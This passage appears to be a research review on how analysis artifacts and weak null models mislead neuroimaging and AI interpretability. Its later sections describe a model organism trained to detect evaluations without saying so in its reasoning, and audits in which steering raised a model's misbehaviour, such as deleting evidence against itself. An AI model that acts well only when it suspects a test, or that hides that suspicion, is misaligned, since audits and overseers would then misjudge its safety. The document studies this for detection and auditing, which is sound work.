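The most effective methods also use up the most data. Each scan in this comparison had 120 usable frames, so 36 regressors removed 30% of the independent variation before censoring removed any frames. Strict censoring can use up even more. In *Continuous evaluation of denoising strategies in resting-state fMRI connectivity* (Wang, Meisler and colleagues, 2024), it removed an average of 53 of the 168 frames in a dataset made up mostly of children. Limits on motion had already excluded 58% of the children and 27% of the adults, and the children who remained may not have been typical.

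A method can get a good (low) score in such a benchmark by deleting real signal along with the noise, so a low score doesn't prove that the method is good. Ciric and colleagues acknowledge this and add that motion can reflect a real trait. They cite evidence that people who usually move a lot have distinctive connectivity even in scans where they keep still. Agreement between repeated scans isn't a reliable check either. People who fidget in one scan tend to fidget in the next, so the artifact can make the scans agree.

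The best method also depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues found that light censoring left the least motion in the dataset with children, while a component-based method did best in a dataset of adults. The software version mattered too. On the dataset with children, ICA-AROMA performed about as well as minimal cleaning in one version of a popular program and worse in a later version.

### The dispute over the global signal

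The whole-brain signal in the table is the average of all voxels at each moment, or global signal. Global signal regression (GSR) subtracts from each voxel the part that follows this average:

x′ᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) − βᵢ g(t)

Here xᵢ is the signal in voxel i, g is the global signal, and βᵢ is the slope from regressing xᵢ on g. These slopes average exactly one, so the cleaned signals average zero at every moment. Each voxel's covariances with all voxels, including itself, therefore add up to zero. A voxel's covariance with itself is positive, so at least one of the others must be negative.

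A 2005 study reported that two large brain networks rise and fall in opposition, but it had used global signal regression (GSR) without examining how GSR affected the result. In 2009, Murphy and colleagues showed that GSR forces negative correlations to appear and advised against using it. Fox and colleagues confirmed the mathematics but concluded that GSR can be useful. Murphy and Fox later reviewed the dispute together in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017).

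Suppose a brain has three regions of equal size, with unrelated signals of the same strength. After global signal regression (GSR), every pair of regions has a correlation of −0.5. With 100 unrelated regions, the correlation is only about −0.01, so the size of the artifact depends on how many independent parts the brain has. Murphy and Fox say it is unclear how well models with a few regions represent real scans.

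Saad, Gotts and colleagues (2012) are more concerned in *Trouble at Rest* about comparisons between groups. Suppose that in a second group of people, regions 1 and 2 have identical signals, while region 3 is still unrelated to both. After GSR, the correlation between regions 1 and 3 is −0.5 in the first group and −1 in the second, although the true value is zero in both. In their simulation with added noise, one real difference of this kind produced false differences throughout the model brain.

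The main argument for GSR is that it effectively removes artifacts from motion, which tends to lower the signal across the whole brain. Five of the six most effective methods in the comparison by Ciric and colleagues included it. But it cleaned long-range connections better than short-range ones, so the remaining artifact depended on the distance between brain regions.

Defenders also point out that the mathematics doesn't determine which regions become negatively correlated, or whether they are the same regions in different people. In a rat study that Murphy and Fox describe, two connected brain areas were negatively correlated in awake rats with or without GSR, but not in anaesthetized rats, even with GSR. *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model* reports that a network model of the mouse cortex can explain the pattern of negative correlations after GSR. But in another study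 that Murphy and Fox cite, GSR produced some negative correlations that didn't appear in recordings from electrodes on the brain.

The global signal is also partly neural. In monkeys, electrical activity at a single site correlated with the fMRI signal across nearly the whole cortex. In people, caffeine makes the global signal smaller and increases electrical signs of alertness. Researchers who study alertness could therefore remove what they are looking for if they subtract the global signal. Murphy and Fox compare the choice of whether to subtract it to studying ripples on a windy pond. A researcher may need to subtract the ripples that cover the whole pond to find where a pebble fell, but needs those same ripples to tell the wind's direction.

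They conclude that GSR is neither right nor wrong in itself, and note that reviewers now often ask for results with and without it. A finding that appears only with GSR may be an artifact, or GSR may have removed noise that was hiding it. Saad and colleagues reject GSR outright for resting-state studies. Murphy and Fox share some of their concern about group comparisons, and advise caution if the groups differ in noise or network structure.

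### When removing a confound adds it

Regression can also insert the information it is meant to remove. A confound is something related to both the measurements and the label a classifier predicts. The standard remedy is to regress each measurement on the confound and train the classifier on what remains. Performance should usually fall, because the classifier can no longer use the confound.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, found the opposite when they tried to identify attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from recordings of speech. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, their classifier reached 0.71 with the original measurements and 0.86 after they removed age, sex, education and a depression score. Removing the depression score alone gave 0.91. They then shuffled each speech measurement among the participants, which destroyed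 any link with ADHD, and removed the depression score from the shuffled data. The classifier still reached 0.84.

For example, suppose a measurement is always 0 or 1, with an average of 0.50 in people with depression and 0.52 in people without it. Regressing out depression subtracts each group's average. The values become −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.52 and 0.48 in the second, so each person's value now reveals their group. A decision tree can use these tiny differences because it splits data at multiple cut-offs, but a linear classifier can't separate the two groups with a single cut-off.

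Testing on new people doesn't reveal the leakage, because the correction uses their depression scores too. Shuffling the measurements before correction can reveal it, but in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the confound leaked even though the shuffled data showed no sign of it. Better performance after correction doesn't prove leakage either, since removing a confound can uncover a signal it had masked.

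Researchers can also try to control a confound through experimental design. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can fail. In its example, each of four runs contains one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two. The signal is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, regardless of condition. Both conditions average 15, so a comparison of averages correctly finds no difference.

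Suppose a classifier learns from three runs and predicts the fourth. If A came first in the fourth run, the training averages are 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B. In the test run, A's value of 10 is closer to B's average, and B's value of 20 is closer to A's, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so its accuracy is 0%.

A researcher might check whether people's reaction times are the cause, since they could have the same order effect. Comparing average reaction times would again show no difference, but running the classifier on them would also give 0% accuracy and expose the problem. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running the main study's exact analysis on control measurements, the design variables and simulated data with no effect.

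### Many analysts and convincing pictures

Different reasonable analysis choices can lead to different answers, even when no one makes an obvious mistake. In a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same fMRI data. No two teams used identical methods, and on average 20% of teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, which is substantial because the maximum possible is 50%.

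The teams' brain maps were often similar even when their yes-or-no answers differed, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from their significance thresholds. Sharing complete maps would let other researchers see this, and Nichols argues on the NISOx blog that it should be standard practice.

Generative AI makes selection harder to notice because its output can look convincing regardless of the input. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano et al., 2024) re-examined two methods that reconstruct what a person is seeing by translating brain activity into image features and giving these to an image generator. One published study had generated five images per scan and shown the one most similar to the original picture. When Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values among the test scans and picked the best of five, they still got convincing images.

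Besides selection, the dataset itself was a problem. Its pictures fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes and airplanes, and the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures. When the researchers left a whole group out of training, the translated features often had 0% accuracy at identifying the correct group. A common score, which measures how often the result resembles the right picture more than another picture, still often stayed above chance. On a different dataset, the methods turned simple geometric shapes into realistic images that looked little like the shapes.

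Shirakawa and colleagues also gave the generators the correct image features instead of features decoded from brain activity. The generated images had the right subject but didn't closely match the originals, so even perfect brain decoding wouldn't have reproduced what people saw. An older method reproduced the pictures well in both datasets, so the failure doesn't apply to all image reconstruction. Tools that turn a language model's activations into written descriptions could fail in the same way, by producing fluent text that depends little on the activations.

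### Subtracting a direction from a language model

The PC1 bypass for sparse autoencoders subtracts the dominant direction from a language model's activations, which resembles global signal regression. Both remove a large shared pattern that hides smaller ones, and both can remove real structure. Saad and colleagues extend their objection to any method that splits a combined signal into components without separating signal from noise. Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so it can't show whether the largest one is noise.

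The subtraction can also make unrelated concepts look like opposites. If the vectors for three unrelated concepts are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting their average gives every pair a cosine similarity of −0.5. GSR does the same to the correlations between three unrelated brain regions. Removing PC1 has a similar effect on channels. If PC1 lies entirely within two channels that rise together, what remains in them after the subtraction has a correlation of −1.

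Interpretability researchers should therefore report results with and without the subtraction, and test what it removes. They can train a probe on the removed part alone. If that probe detects deception, for example, the subtraction is discarding possible evidence. They can also hold the removed part at its average value, as Delisle and Tan did with PC1, and see which behaviours change. Neuroscientists have no way to hold the global signal constant in a person's brain, which is one reason their dispute has lasted so long.

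If a finding appears only after the subtraction, researchers can't tell from the comparison whether the subtraction uncovered the finding or created it. They can investigate by applying the same subtraction to a null model. If the finding appears there too, the subtraction is enough to produce it.

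## Do interpretability methods find structure where there is none, and miss it where it exists?

Researchers check for false findings with null models and for missed ones with planted signals. Sparse autoencoders have done badly on both tests.

### Early tests on random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested methods for making saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, so it could no longer recognize anything. Some methods still produced plausible maps, so a plausible map is poor evidence of what a network has learned.

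Probes have a similar weakness. Around the same time, other researchers recovered linguistic information from random representations with surprisingly high accuracy. Part of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself, and in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure that part. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and the random labels with 90%. It could have memorized most of the parts of speech too, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence that the language model represents them.

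### Sentiment in a random BERT

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues built a language-model version of the salmon scan. They gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT model with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Then they correlated each layer's principal components with sentiment. Some correlations passed an uncorrected threshold of p = 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

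The correlations came from running many tests, and a standard correction for multiple testing should remove them. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss. A BERT with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so the average of those vectors roughly shows which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative reviews. The accuracy is real, but it would be an artifact if used as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

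Méloux and colleagues sort the failures of interpretability methods into four types:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the random seed, the dataset or an uncorrected number of tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch with the claim.** Researchers measure one thing, such as whether a probe can read a property, and claim another, such as that the model computes it.

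They consider non-identifiability the deepest problem, because more data doesn't solve it. In their example, nodes A and B both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting every node outside it to 0 and checking the output. The output is correct with A alone, with B alone and with both, so the test can't single out one circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small.

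A different intervention can distinguish between the explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. If only B mattered, it would output 0, so that explanation is wrong. The same test on B rules out the explanation that only A matters. In a large model, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Self-repair makes these interventions harder to find, since a backup component may act only when another one is missing.

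### The test against a null model

To check for false findings, Méloux and colleagues propose a randomization test:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data, and compute it for the real model.
2. Create B null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights each time.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline on each null model, including the training of the probe.
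4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the real model and between 60% and 75% on 20 random networks. The p-value is the fraction of all 21 networks, including the real model, on which the probe reaches at least 80%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If the probe had reached 82% on one of the random networks, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095. Including the real model in the count keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few random networks are used. Using more random networks allows smaller p-values, with a minimum of about 0.0099 for 100 networks.

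If researchers choose the best layer for the real model, they have to choose the best layer for each null model too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUCs for probes of correctness in medical question answering. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The probes scored 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 across layers with shuffled labels. But the best layers with shuffled labels scored up to 0.622, and these best-layer scores are a fairer baseline than the average when the real score also comes from a chosen layer.

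This doesn't have to take much compute. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, gives a formula for repeating the search over layers with every shuffle. For probes whose predictions are linear in the labels, 1,000 shuffles take seconds on a laptop because most of the calculation doesn't involve the labels. Logistic regression doesn't allow this shortcut.

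### Which question each null answers

| Null | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture, tokenizer and text | Does training add anything? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also what the model learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One layer reset | All the other trained layers | Does the finding depend on what that layer learned? |
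| Activations rotated at random | All lengths and angles | Does the finding depend on individual neurons or channels? |
| Shuffled labels | The model and its activations | Do the activations relate to the labels at all? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Does the finding depend on later training? |

Some pairings of method and null are useless. For example, an ordinary linear probe is as accurate on rotated activations as on the real ones, whatever the model has learned, because the probe's weights can rotate with the activations.

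Shuffled labels are the easiest baseline to beat. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes consistently beat this baseline, but in some models and layers they didn't clearly beat a classifier that saw only the words of the text. Models with random weights are a stricter baseline than shuffled labels. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recorded brain responses, uses random-weight models to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout.

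The result of a permutation test also depends on how the data are shuffled. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between one interpretability measure and the transfer scores of 21 models. Shuffling the scores freely gave p = 0.0001, but shuffling them only within each model family gave p = 0.405. Differences between families could therefore explain the correlation, although the stricter test also has less power to detect a real effect.

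Méloux and colleagues tried the random-weight test on three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random BERTs at any layer. Part-of-speech probes beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

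The third task was the world map, which Wu and colleagues found in all 17 of their models but compared only with shuffled labels. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network they explained clearly more than the random ones. The model learns something about geography in its layers, but a large part of the map comes from the names.

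A low p-value is evidence against only the null hypothesis that researchers tested. A trained network differs from one with random weights in many ways, so a higher score on the trained network doesn't show that it contains the particular mechanism a researcher describes.

### Do researchers need all this statistics?

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they allow, how they measure error, and whether their claim is descriptive, predictive or causal. They also want researchers to report how well the best explanation fits, whether others fit equally well, how much the result varies across seeds and datasets, and which nulls it beats. These requirements are for testing hypotheses, not for exploratory work that generates them.

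One objection is that better methods will fix the failures without a new framework. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the fixes so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical. A realist might object that a network runs one particular algorithm, so researchers should look for that algorithm instead of comparing explanations. But they would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Preferring simple explanations can help, though not in the example with A and B, where both explanations are equally simple. Describing a model's behaviour statistically, without causal claims, avoids some of these problems but can't support a claim that a component carries out a particular step.

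The pragmatic objection, that the origin of a useful explanation may not matter, is harder to answer. Méloux and colleagues reply that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no null. That is true, but a probe that reliably flags requests for weapons is useful even if a probe on a random network would work equally well. In that case, the comparison with the random network shows that a simple word filter might do the same job.

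### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. For some copies, they redrew every weight matrix at random with the same mean and variance as the original. For others, they redrew all the weights except the token embeddings. They also used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token every time it appeared, so the input no longer identified the words.

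They then scored 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether markers in other examples correctly showed where the feature was active. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Trained models had a clearer advantage over randomized ones at the smallest model sizes.

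The control shows that the score can be low. The randomized models, like the trained one, had a consistent vector for each token, which the control lacked. A random network keeps words distinguishable, so a feature can respond to a single word, which makes it easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the trained model from the randomized ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomized models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The usual score didn't reflect this difference in what the SAEs had found.

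Other methods pass the random-weight test more easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for 175 target features in models' raw dimensions. The search found none of them in random-weight versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random-weight Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the leftover signal to similarities between the input embeddings. Each model had only one random-weight version, so the formula above couldn't give a p-value below 0.5.

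### What a random network passes on

A random network isn't an empty system, because it still processes real text. Suppose the activations entering a layer are

x = D z + noise

where z is a long list of mostly zero values, such as which words are present, and the columns of D are their directions. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

W x = (W D) z + W × noise

The sparse list z stays the same and only its directions change, to W D, so an SAE can find z again. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks create apparent structure. An SAE could rebuild the outputs of a random two-layer network with fairly few features, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

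A feature that also appears in a random network can still be meaningful. If a feature responds to the word "bomb" in both the trained and the random network, it detects that word, and an auditor could use it to find prompts that mention bombs. Its presence in the random network undermines only the claim that it reflects something the model learned. To test that claim, Méloux and colleagues propose measuring how far the trained model scores above the random baseline. This measure can still mislead if a property can already be read almost perfectly from the embeddings, because the layers can then add little to the score however much they use that property.

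Comparing trained networks with random ones is more informative when the property isn't visible in individual tokens. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess models in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. A knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, so no single input token reveals it. Deception is similar because it depends on how a statement relates to what the model represents as true.

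### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at their random starting values.
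- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The random encoder weights stay fixed, so training can't choose what each feature responds to, beyond setting a threshold.

Their headline comparison uses the best restricted version on each test. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability (compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE), 0.69 for probing (0.72) and 0.73 for editing (0.72). But the best version differs from test to test, as these results from the middle of Gemma-2-2B show.

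| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted SAE matched the fully trained one on every measure. Across all settings, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each setting had only three training runs, which makes differences harder to detect.

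The restricted SAEs are also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction, so the soft-frozen decoder has room to learn. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to a new direction to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder versions also both have a trained encoder, which determines what activates a feature, and this is what the interpretability score measures. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

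The tests are part of the problem. For the probing test, researchers pick the most useful of 73,728 features for each concept, so some will match a concept by chance. The editing test checks whether an SAE can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The score averages success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At one layer of Llama-3-8B, a restricted SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 for editing and the fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so the test barely distinguished the two.

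Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but they say they are not rejecting SAEs. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion about the tests.

### When the null hides a real effect

A badly chosen null can also make real structure look like noise. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of a direction lies within a small subspace built from moral concepts, and compared this score with the scores of random directions that had the same covariance as the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one channel with massive activations held 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it, and a direction had to score above 0.92 to stand out from them. In OLMo-3, where no channel dominated, the threshold was 0.26. The paper's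 main remedy is to give every channel the same variance before computing both the directions and the null.

A positive control, a case where the structure is known to exist, can reveal when a method misses it. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much moral directions overlapped with the subspace they belonged to, at the last template token before OLMo-3's reply. The directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the random threshold of 0.557. The activations there varied along only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlapped heavily with the subspace. The method would have missed any overlap at that token, so a low score for another direction, such as refusal, would not be evidence that it doesn't overlap with the subspace.

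### Planted features that sparse autoencoders miss

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at different strengths. They matched the SAEs' settings to the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time.

When every planted feature was equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three out of 3,200, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.8. SAEs can explain variance without finding the features because, with so many directions in so few dimensions, many wrong combinations add up to nearly the right vector. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to recover them.

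In a more realistic version, the planted features appeared in anywhere from about one in 16 activations to one in 316,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while the other three found only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE loses little accuracy by ignoring a feature that is almost never active, so it could easily miss a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

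The features in this test were independent, unlike those in real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered features best. In one setting of that benchmark, BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.49.

### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can also build a whole network around a known algorithm. Tracr, a compiler released by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights, so its users know which components carry out each step. They can then count how many of those components a circuit-finding method finds and how many others it wrongly includes. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, therefore uses networks trained with gradient descent but constrained to follow a known circuit.

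A known circuit may not be the only correct answer. In the example with A and B, a method that returns only A would score lower for missing B, even though A alone reproduces the network's output. In earlier work on toy networks, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, some of them in random networks.

### A model that hides its awareness of tests

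To study behaviours in larger models, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular property. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detects when it is being tested but doesn't mention this in its reasoning. To show why this matters, the paper cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned them only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

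Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model on edited examples to stop it from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. Researchers can use the symbol to label each response. The table shows how often the symbol appeared when a system prompt told the model that it belonged to the fictional family.

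| Prompts | No statement about testing | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using methods built on the original Qwen model. These included ten linear probes and 22 readouts of the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that approximates the effect of later layers. They also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method just before the model began its reasoning, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

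| Prompts | Best of ten probes | Best Jacobian lens readout | Best activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these figures are probably too high, since each is the best result from many versions of a method, taken at the position where that method did best. The BIG-Bench Hard results are also confounded, because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

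A direction that changes a behaviour isn't necessarily a good detector of it. One direction had a median AUC of 0.485, but when Donnelly and colleagues pushed the activations along it, the symbol's frequency on HarmBench rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. Pushing the other way reduced it to 0.2%.

Some wrong predictions may not be the method's fault. The symbol correlated with signs of an exam question that the original model mentioned in its reasoning (0.42), but not with that model's suspicions about the purpose of a request (−0.09), so a probe that correctly detected such a suspicion on HarmBench would often count as wrong. The methods also came from the original model, and training may have changed how the model represents evaluation. An auditor could train probes on the deployed model itself, which might work better. In other ways the test was easy, because the cues were obvious and the model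 revealed its judgement in every labelled response.

### From planted structure to natural structure

The way researchers plant a behaviour in a model strongly affects how easily they can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues trained small OLMo and Gemma models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to mention submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They tried to detect the behaviours with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

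Detection still varied greatly between training methods, and no method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal preference training than when they added them afterwards. They were usually much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

This casts doubt on good results with standard model organisms, which usually get their quirk from brief, narrow fine-tuning. Earlier researchers found that such fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that these changes often reveal the quirk. A behaviour that arises gradually in ordinary training may leave no such trace, and an auditor may have no earlier version of the model that lacks the behaviour to use for comparison.

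LIGO's injections have less of this weakness, because the planted signal passes through most of the detector as a real one does. Nobody has shown that extra training plants a behaviour in the form that ordinary training would give it.

A method's failures on planted signals are somewhat more informative than its successes. If it misses a planted signal that should be easy to find, researchers have little reason to trust it on a harder natural one. But a failure can also come from something peculiar to the planted signal, as the mismatch between the § symbol and suspicion about requests shows.

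The SAE results are ambiguous in a similar way. TopK was far better than the other types on artificial data, but on real activations its restricted versions did nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage came from the artificial setup. But their results also show that the tests they used on real activations can't reliably distinguish learned features from random ones, so TopK might still be better at finding real features even though those tests wouldn't show it.

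To settle such questions, researchers would need natural mechanisms already identified by independent means. Well-studied circuits, such as the name-copying heads in GPT-2, come closest, but researchers found them with the same kinds of ablation and patching that they would be testing.

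## Which artifact controls should a safety audit run before it makes a claim?

Developers already use interpretability in the safety assessments they publish with new models. Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested a model, contain detailed examples. Several concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass an audit and still be dangerous.

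### What published audits report

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a reason to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. Researchers then steered it away from 14 directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness, one at a time. Ten of these were SAE features and four came from contrasting prompts. Steering away from the most effective directions raised the misbehaviour rate to 8–9%, but for most directions the rate was 1–5% or zero.

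As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones, and the model never misbehaved, so the size of the steering vector alone doesn't explain the result. Chance doesn't explain it either, even though 8–9% is the highest of 14 results. If every direction had a true rate of 1%, the highest of 14 would reach 8 out of 100 only about once in 9,000 experiments.

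The size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbled text, and doesn't report using separate prompts for the tuning. The vectors from contrasting prompts varied in length, so the random features are a fair comparison only for the SAE features. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour.

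These caveats are easy to miss. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of a proposal for more practical interpretability research, calls 8% a "more realistic" misalignment rate than the original zero. But 8% is roughly the rate under the most effective of 14 pushes, which isn't the same as the rate when the model believes a situation is real. In separate scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero whichever direction the researchers used.

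Anthropic used better controls for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It built its comparison vectors the same way as its steering vectors, but from neutral pairs, such as a sentence about a train arriving and one about it leaving. It also set the steering strength to a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer.

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in the same model with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. It applied the verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each turn. In its audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, including those where the model openly mentioned a test. In ordinary internal coding sessions, about 0.3% of turns did, or seven of roughly 2,700.

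That negative control is useful but easy to pass. The audits included a request to buy weapons-grade uranium, and the verbalizer might also describe a real request like that as a test. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations.

For Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic examined whether a different version of the model thought about how graders would score its code during training. The researchers recorded activations at the final colon of "The Assistant is writing code:" and of longer prompts about grading. Steering with the difference between these activations made the model less likely to show certain habits, such as flagging minor decisions as judgment calls.

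These prompts differ in length as well as topic. The plain prompt has five words, and the three prompts about grading have 13 to 18. The control was again the pair of sentences about a train, which differ by only one word in length, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from length. A better control would add about ten words unrelated to grading. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because within the same coding environments, activations matched the grading vectors more closely in transcripts where the verbalizer had also found grader awareness.

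Anthropic's accounts of these experiments don't include results for other random seeds of the SAEs or verbalizers, comparisons with and without special or extreme-norm tokens, or the share of known cases that a method detects. The closest they come is a check in the Sonnet 4.5 card, in which four SAE features modestly separated responses that mentioned a test from those that didn't.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

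Most of these findings are claims that something is present, such as "the model represents this situation as a test", and they need null models and comparison directions. A claim that something is absent instead needs evidence that the method would have detected it if it were there.

Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with SAEs and couldn't find it, although the verbalizer and the contrasting prompts both suggested that it was common. The researchers suspect that their SAEs lacked suitable features or that their method of interpreting features was inadequate. A team that had used only SAEs could have reported that the model showed no grader awareness.

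Claims of absence matter most in an overall safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, based partly on an alignment assessment, that unknown severe misalignment across the company's models is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

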